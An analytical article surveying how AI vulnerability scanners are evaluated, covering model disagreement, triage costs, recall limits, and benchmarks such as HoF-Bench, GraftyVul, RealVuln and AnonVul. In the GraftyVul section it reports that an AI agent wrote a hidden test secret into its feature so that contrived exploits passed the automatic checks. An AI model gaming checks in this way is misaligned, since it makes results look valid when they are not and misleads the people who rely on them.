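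The models also gave different severity ratings. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Testing showed it was a low-severity flaw. Of the 55 issues the models rated high or critical, 31 kept a high rating after automated proof-of-concept tests. Echo hasn't named the projects because disclosure is still under way, so outsiders can't yet check the 121 issues against the maintainers' verdicts.

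Markovic (2026) reports in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* that Contrast Security ran three AI scanners on one codebase, and they agreed on 5% of findings. When the company ran a single scanner three times on identical code, only 17% of the findings came up again.

The second result makes the first harder to interpret, because if repeated runs of one scanner usually produce different findings, much of the disagreement between scanners may be chance. Echo concludes that the choice of model determines which flaws a team will see, but testing that requires comparing the difference between models with the difference between repeated runs of one model. Agreement also depends on when two reports count as the same finding. A rule that requires the same line of code will give a lower agreement figure than one that requires the same underlying cause.

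An academic experiment found more overlap. Wang and colleagues, who built CyberGym, also had two OpenAI models search the current code of 431 projects without giving them a description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed new vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. GPT-5 found four of the seven that GPT-4.1 had found. This search counted only flaws that cause a crash, which are easier to confirm and match than the wider range in Echo's study.

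*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) gives maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a serious flaw, partly because it considers another model increasingly likely to find the same flaw. In one case that VulnCheck describes, AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. The ledger's count of duplicates also jumped from two in September to over 1,650 in November. Some of that increase may be late bookkeeping, since the ledger went without an update from May until early September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

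Different people can often rediscover the same bug even when any two scans have few findings in common. Suppose each scan has a 10% chance of finding the missing width check in Larkspur, the hypothetical image library. The chance that two independent scans both find it is only 1%. But if 20 people scan the library independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%, and the volunteers may well receive the same report several times.

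### The price of reading the findings

Contrast's study also produced a widely quoted cost comparison. An AI scan of a company's application cost $315, and triaging the findings cost an estimated $128,000. Stenberg's slides quote the calculation, which assumes an engineer spends 30 minutes on each of 3,560 findings, for a total of 1,780 hours at about $72 an hour.

The total depends almost entirely on the 30 minutes allowed for triaging each finding. It would be about $43,000 at ten minutes, which is how long Tencent employees estimated it takes to review one static analyser alarm. It would be about $1 million at four hours, which is modest by curl's standards. Contrast has an interest in making triage look expensive, but even $43,000 is over 100 times the cost of the scan.

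Searching for vulnerabilities is now cheap. In Echo's study, the search cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. *Revelio* describes a scan of nine open-source projects for about $300 in total, in which a small model proposed flaws and a larger one tried to prove them. Maintainers can't limit the number of reports by declining to scan their own code, since anyone else can now afford to scan it.

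In March 2026, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for reports of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Node.js then paused its own bounty, which had relied on that money.

### Field findings and benchmark flaws

The flaws that AI tools find in curl differ from those in most benchmarks. Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May 2026 and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities, whereas the CyberGym benchmark consists mainly of memory errors. Years of fuzzing have removed most of the memory errors in curl that a fuzzer can reach. The remaining defects, many of which never cause a crash, were often mixed-up variables, mishandled return codes, or code that contradicted its own comments or a network protocol's specification.

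The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted cruder flaws in curl. Three were null-pointer errors in code for network protocols they had made up. A tool could find all three and still miss a subtle error in how curl checks certificates.

AISLE's discoveries also cover more than memory errors. Of the 95 that Simecek and colleagues selected for a benchmark, 37 involve authorization or authentication, which barely appear in datasets mined from C and C++ fixes. Half of the eight projects in the selection are web applications, so that share isn't typical of software in general, or even of AISLE's whole list.

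*Revelio* found 19 vulnerabilities in files that OSS-Fuzz had already been fuzzing. CyberGym's tasks all come from crashes found by fuzzers, so the benchmark leaves out flaws that fuzzers miss, which are the ones where an AI scanner helps most.

Wang and colleagues report that CyberGym scores correlate strongly with the discovery of new vulnerabilities, based on GPT-5 doing better than GPT-4.1 at both. But a comparison of two models can only show that they rank in the same order on the benchmark and in live projects. Two newer models that score 84% and 85% might still differ greatly in what they find or in how many false reports they send.

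These benchmarks also don't measure much of what the curl team complains about. A grader that checks only for the right flaw will give full marks to a report that is ten times longer than necessary, exaggerates the severity or duplicates an earlier report.

### Missed flaws and publicised ones

Maintainers' records can show that a scanner's finding is real and, if the maintainers log their hours, how long it took to review. Nobody can calculate a scan's recall (the share of a project's flaws that it found) from these records, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. Flaws discovered later show only that the scan missed at least some.

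In its May scan of curl, Mythos reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The maintainers accepted one as a low-severity flaw, judged one an ordinary bug and rejected three, which described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation. According to AISLE (2026), Stenberg's announcement of the single flaw prompted other researchers to search for more. The next release fixed a record 18 CVEs. AISLE had found six of them, including the oldest security flaw yet reported in curl.

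If those 18 had been the only vulnerabilities in the code that Mythos scanned in May, its recall would have been about 6%. Another 18 were awaiting publication in mid-November, although some of them may be in code written since the scan. The true recall was therefore probably lower than 6%, but nobody can say by how much. AISLE's recall is just as uncertain. AISLE emphasises in its announcement that it found more than twice as many CVEs as the next AI platform, but that comparison doesn't measure how many flaws every platform missed.

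Companies also choose which successes to announce. A vendor that scans 100 projects and finds serious flaws in three can publish three impressive, accurate accounts without mentioning the other 97. Complaints are selective too, because a maintainer who receives two good reports a year has little reason to write about them.

Even a complete record from curl would be a poor guide to other software. Few projects have been tested as much, so a scanner that finds only trivial problems in curl might find serious ones in a neglected library. AISLE's list is consistent with this, as 47% of its CVEs are rated high or critical. But curl now handles minor reports in public, so outsiders can at least read the rejected findings alongside the confirmed ones.

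## Benchmarks built from findings in the field

A flaw that one scanner finds in a live project can become a test for other scanners. Two research groups built benchmarks this way in 2026, one from an AI system's published CVEs and the other from a security company's findings in its clients' code. A third group labelled the flaws in small, deliberately vulnerable web applications to compare scanners on more realistic code than Juliet's.

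### HoF-Bench and the flaws AISLE found

Simecek and colleagues built HoF-Bench from 95 of the CVEs on AISLE's public list. They chose eight projects in which a single version contained at least five of AISLE's discoveries, so running the benchmark requires only eight downloads. Four are widely used C programs or libraries (OpenSSL, GnuTLS, curl and the Apache web server), and the other four are web applications. Cross-site scripting is the most common weakness (nine cases), followed by SQL injection and incorrect authorization (eight each).

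For each CVE, the scanner gets the whole project and a list of one to seven files to examine, which always includes the main vulnerable file. The listed files have a median of 911 lines. The scanner doesn't get the CVE's number, description or fix.

A finding counts only if it identifies the same code, cause, means of attack and harm as the CVE. On Larkspur, a scanner would have to report that the row-copying function never checks the width, that an attacker can set the width in an image file, and that the copy then overwrites memory. A warning about a different overflow in the same file would not count. A larger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, decides whether each finding matches, with the name of the model that wrote it hidden. Nobody has checked these decisions by hand, and GPT-5.6 Terra comes from the same company as the model that did best.

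The researchers gave ten small, cheap models four tries each. GPT-5.6 Luna found 65 of the 95 CVEs (68%) in at least one try, and the weakest model, Mistral Small 4, found 38. Together, the ten models found 85.

On average, a model found only about two-thirds as many CVEs in one try as in four. Combining models worked better than repeating one. Twelve tries split among three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four tries with Luna found 65 for $128.

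### Results by language and findings to read

The next table shows how many of the CVEs the models found in four tries when they were also given a short, model-written briefing on the code.

| Language | CVEs | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

The mix of flaws doesn't explain the difference between languages. Among authorization and login flaws, which occur in all three languages, 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw on average, compared with 3.0 for each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence for a web flaw is usually in the listed files, while a C flaw often depends on what many earlier function calls have done.

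However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the project. WeKan, a task-board application, is the only one of the eight projects written mainly in JavaScript, so the 81% comes from a single program. The C projects have also had years of fuzzing and expert review, so few easily found flaws remain in them.

Excluding repeats, the models reported 3.4 findings for each CVE they found, or 4.1 with the briefing. The briefing increased the number of findings by a quarter, but successes rose only from 493 to 514 out of 950 model-CVE pairs. For most teams, the 21 additional successes wouldn't justify reading the extra findings.

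Three or four findings per real flaw leaves reviewers with less to check than a typical static analyser does. But the ratio doesn't give the scanner's precision, because nobody checked the findings that didn't match. Some may be real flaws, and a few may be CVEs from other tasks in the benchmark, since a finding counts only in its own task.

All the listed files also come from tasks with a known flaw. The models produced about two findings per task. At that rate, they would produce well over 1,000 for a project of 613,000 lines, the median size in CyberGym-E2E. The real number would probably be lower because most code looks less suspicious than these files, but HoF-Bench has no harmless tasks with which to measure the difference.

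A test that gives less help suggests how much the file lists matter. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) describes a benchmark from Vercel, a company that sells access to AI models. The benchmark uses a version of an open-source codebase from just before its developers fixed many flaws. Vercel keeps the codebase's name secret. A model scans 50 files and tries to find 231 flaws that people have confirmed. Luna found 10% of them at a medium reasoning setting, the one HoF-Bench used, and 22.9% at a higher one.

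HoF-Bench's four tries explain only part of the gap, since one try usually finds two-thirds as many flaws as four. Its scanner also makes a separate attempt for each CVE on about 900 lines of code, whereas a scanner on DeepsecBench has more than four known flaws per file to report. The codebases differ too, and DeepsecBench is kept secret so that models can't answer from memory. Luna's 68% therefore measures how well it recognises a flaw once someone has pointed it to the right few files.

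### GraftyVul and a company's private findings

Security companies see many flaws that never get a CVE, but they can't simply publish their clients' code. Ram and colleagues worked with one such company, Nullify, to recreate its findings in other programs. Their system, GraftyVul, uses five AI agents:

1. The first starts from a static analyser's finding in a client's code, traces how untrusted data reaches the dangerous operation, and describes the flaw.
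2. The second plans a feature for a different program, called the host, that would have a similar flaw.
3. The third writes the feature and checks that the host still passes its own tests.
4. The fourth writes an exploit.
5. The fifth compares the new flaw with the original and sends it back if they differ too much.

In one published example, the original program creates databases on request and puts the user's chosen password directly into an SQL command. The copy has the same flaw in a different web application, in a feature that sets up accounts for new customers. The example is based on a public CVE, so it reveals nothing about Nullify's clients.

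To check each exploit, a script hides a secret in the host program. The exploit must read or change the secret in the altered program and fail to do so in the original. Of 1,361 completed runs, 301 passed these checks. The researchers inspected all 301 and rejected 89 as contrived. In those cases the third agent had found the secret and written it into the new feature, so the exploit could read it without any real weakness in the program.

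That left 212 flaws in five languages, at a cost of about $17 each. The final set may still include contrived flaws. When Ram and colleagues told the agent to write some, a third of them passed the automatic checks.

GraftyVul also can't reproduce flaws that only crash the program, because they don't reveal or change the hidden secret. CyberGym, by contrast, accepts only flaws that cause a crash.

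### How varied and how faithful the copies are

A dataset of 200 nearly identical flaws would be of little use. Ram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It estimates how many truly different items a collection contains, and ranges from 1, if all the items are identical, to the total number of items, if none resembles another.

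Suppose a dataset has 50 copies of a missing width check and 50 copies of an unrelated missing permission check. Its Vendi score is 2. With 90 copies of the first and 10 of the second, the score is about 1.4, because the rarer flaw adds little variety. Real flaws resemble each other to different degrees, so the calculation starts with a table of the similarity between every pair. From this table it derives weights λ that add up to 1 (the table's eigenvalues divided by the number of items), and then computes:

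score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

In the second example, the weights that aren't zero are 0.9 and 0.1, the shares of the two kinds of flaw.

For GraftyVul, a language model summarised how each flaw works, which operation it abuses and what the surrounding feature does. The similarity of two flaws depended on the words their summaries shared. GraftyVul scored 102 out of a possible 135, slightly below the median of 109.2 in a comparison with 13 other datasets. The maximum was 135 because the researchers cut the larger datasets to 135 examples.

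Among the datasets with reproducible exploits, only ARVO scored higher than GraftyVul. That ranking partly reflects dataset size, since VJBench and Vul4J have just 40 and 62 flaws and couldn't have reached GraftyVul's 102 however varied they were. ARVO's high score is surprising because almost all its flaws are memory errors. However, the summaries describe the surrounding feature as well as the flaw, so the same overflow can look quite different in an image reader and a network tool.

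A count of weakness types and languages is easier to interpret. The table shows some of the datasets compared. VJBench and Vul4J contain real Java flaws, and PyVul takes its examples from public advisories about Python packages.

| Dataset | Types of weakness | Languages | Way to trigger each flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraftyVul | 23 | Python, TypeScript, Java, Go, C# | Yes |
| ARVO | 13 | C, C++ | Yes |
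| VJBench | 23 | Java | Yes |
| Vul4J | 25 | Java | Yes |
| VGX | 23 | C | No |
| PyVul | 151 | Python | No |
| CVEfixes | 180 | About 30 | No |

GraftyVul's advantage is its working exploits in several languages. The mined datasets cover far more types of weakness but contain only labels, not exploits.

The copies also need to resemble the clients' flaws. For each of the 212 samples, Ram and colleagues used a program to search for the original finding by comparing summaries. The top match was correct for 16% of the samples, compared with 0.47% for random guessing, and the original was in the top ten for 47%. Three people asked to match each of 42 samples to one of ten possible originals were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

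The copies evidently keep some of the original, but often not enough to identify it. Some of the wrong matches may be harmless. If two clients had nearly the same SQL injection flaw, the program could easily match even a faithful copy to the wrong one.

### Three faulty repairs

Nullify used some of the samples to test its own repair tool, and Ram and colleagues describe three failures:

- **Too strict:** A C# feature lists the files in an export folder, but an attacker could make it list other folders. The repair blocked the attack, but the feature then returned an empty list for the export folder itself.
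- **Incomplete:** A Java feature shows the contents of a database table and was open to SQL injection. The repair accepted only table names from an approved list. That list included the table of secrets, and the feature still didn't require a login.
- **Incompatible:** A TypeScript feature ran code that its caller supplied. The repair allowed only a few named operations, which stopped the attack but broke the existing caller.

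The incomplete repair failed GraftyVul's exploit test. The other two passed it and failed only the tests that the researchers had written by hand for each feature. As in the studies of crash patches, a repair could block the known attack and still be bad. These cases are examples of how the tool can fail, and the paper doesn't report how often it does.

All five host programs are demonstration or reference applications, and the researchers wrote two of them. A copied flaw may therefore be much easier to find than the original, which could have been in a large product with years of code. The host programs matter less for testing a repair tool, because the tool is given the flaw's location.

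### RealVuln and deliberately vulnerable applications

*RealVuln* compares 15 scanners on 26 Python web applications written with deliberate flaws for teaching or hacking competitions. The paper comes from a team that sells a scanner called Kolega.Dev. The team labelled 676 flaws by hand and marked 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. One trap passes a user's text to a database library that automatically makes it safe.

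A report counts as correct if it names the right file, an acceptable weakness type and a location within ten lines of the flaw. The comparison includes three rule-based tools, ten language models run as agents with the same instructions, and two AI systems built for security. The table shows seven of these 15 systems.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
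| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 26.3% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | 28.2% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| GitHub's SecLab agent | 60.5% | 7.7% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| SonarQube | 61.1% | 6.5% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

Kolega.Dev ranks first on F3, the measure its makers recommend, but sixth on F1. Based on the published rates, it found about 210 more flaws than Sonnet but made about 770 more false reports, or nearly four extra false reports for each extra flaw.

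The paper ranks specialised systems above general language models, and general language models above rule-based tools. The claim that specialised systems beat general models is weak. It depends on one product, which the paper's authors make, and the other specialised system, GitHub's agent, scored below Semgrep and Snyk. The claim that general models beat rule-based tools is stronger, since all ten models beat all three tools on both F1 and F3. However, the tools ran with their default settings, and careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

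The applications are more realistic than Juliet's test cases because people wrote them with popular web frameworks and each spans several files. But their flaws are there for learners to find, so they are more like planted bugs than mistakes in ordinary software. The labels also apply production standards to teaching code, so an application designed without a login counts as flawed.

The flaws are also dense, with 676 in about 20,000 lines, or one every 30 lines on average. At that density, a report of the right type can land within ten lines of a flaw partly by luck, and the high base rate inflates precision.

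The paper says the language models probably trained on some or all of these public repositories. It argues that the traps reduce the problem, because a model can't work out which lines are safe just from remembering that a file has flaws. But some of these applications have published walkthroughs, and a model that remembered one could identify the vulnerable line despite the traps.

### Flaws missing from the answer key

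Benchmarks built from field findings avoid some of the problems of mined datasets. Every flaw in HoF-Bench has been through disclosure, so its label doesn't depend on guessing which lines of a fix commit were relevant. Both HoF-Bench and GraftyVul include many web flaws in languages other than C.

But these benchmarks can include only flaws that somebody has already found. As with the natural bugs in the fuzzing tests, this may favour tools similar to the one that found the flaws. HoF-Bench contains only what AISLE's system found, and its test scanner follows the design of an AISLE tool. GraftyVul starts from static analyser findings, so it leaves out flaws that no analyser rule detects.

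A single tool's list of findings can be very incomplete. According to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, curl's lead developer wrote in August 2026 that two leading AI scanners had nothing more to report. AISLE says it found six more CVEs within days. A benchmark built from those two scanners' results would have omitted all six.

Endor Labs reduces this problem in its own benchmark by pooling the correct findings of seven tools and adding flaws from manual review. Flaws that both the tools and the reviewers missed are still absent from the benchmark, so each tool's recall looks higher than it is. Snyk (2026) used its own scanner's findings as the reference list. Claude models reported 161 distinct problems that weren't on the list, and 80 of them appeared in only one of five identical runs. Inconsistent findings are more likely to be wrong, but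 some of the unlisted problems could be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed.

RealVuln's manual labels don't depend on a scanner in this way. People can label 20,000 lines, but labeling OpenSSL would be a huge task, and they would still miss some flaws.

### Public names and private clients

HoF-Bench uses public CVEs in famous projects, so models may have been trained on descriptions of the flaws. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps a model to know which software it is testing. Its benchmark, AnonVul, contains 132 recently disclosed flaws in applications' own rules, such as who may create an access token for whom. The researchers removed product names, version numbers and other clues, then checked that each flaw could still be exploited.

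On 20 of the flaws, agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts without the names and 40.83% with them. Some of that gain could come from remembering the flaw itself, and some from knowing how the product normally works, which is legitimate knowledge that any security team has about its own software. The score without names is a better guide to performance on code the model has never seen, such as a company's internal tools. On the full benchmark, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of attempts.

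Private findings avoid the memory problem but are harder for outsiders to check. Ram and colleagues plan to release only samples whose original finding led to a code change that the client has since accepted or declined, and only with the client's permission. These precautions are reasonable, but the mix of flaws then depends partly on what clients are willing to share. Outsiders also can't compare a copy with the original code to judge how faithful it is.

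### Companies that test their own scanners

A company that builds a benchmark can choose the flaws, the scoring and when to publish. Hasan's later post about RealVuln, *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, reports 95% recall for a newer Kolega scanner on the same 26 applications. The next best, GPT-5.5, had 58%. Kolega wrote the answer key, so its developers could have tuned their scanner to these flaws, intentionally or not. The company has published its data and scoring code, so others can recheck the results, but those results don't show how the scanner would do on new code.

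The choice of measure can also determine which tool ranks first. In *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark*, Moya describes a test with 100 real flaws from public CVEs and 100 decoys. The final column of the article's results table gives recall minus the false positive rate.

| System | Real flaws found | Decoys flagged | F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
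| Fluid Attacks with GPT-5 mini | 72 | 66 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Fluid Attacks with Opus 4.8 | 47 | 30 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Fluid Attacks with GPT-5.5 | 19 | 14 | 0.29 | 5 |
| Codex | 9 | 2 | 0.16 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0.15 | 8 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0 |

Fluid Attacks presents the first system as the winner because it found the most flaws and had the highest F1 of the five. But flagging all 200 examples would have given a higher F1, and the winner was barely better than guessing at telling flaws from decoys. The company's version with Opus 4.8 was the best at telling them apart. The article does publish the decoy counts needed to work this out.

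A company that tests its scanner on someone else's benchmark can't choose the flaws, but it still has an incentive to publish only good results. DeepSource ranks its own product first on OpenSSF's benchmark of 165 real flaws, with an F1 of 84.5% against 80.5% for the runner-up. The benchmark is public, so any company can tune its scanner to it before announcing a score.

Buyers can avoid some of these problems by building tests from their own findings. *Proof, Not Promises* describes how Block, a financial technology company, did this after an outsider reported a cross-site scripting flaw through its bug bounty. Engineers marked the flaw's locations in the old code and ran CodeQL with three different sets of rules, all of which scored zero.

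The engineers read the near misses and saw that CodeQL had reported the same flaw in a helper function instead of at the places they had marked. Once they accepted that location too, all three sets of rules passed. CodeQL hadn't reported the flaw in production because a gap in Block's security policy meant that nobody had run it on that code. Block estimates that labelling a useful codebase for such tests takes weeks, which a large company can spare more easily than Larkspur's two volunteers can.
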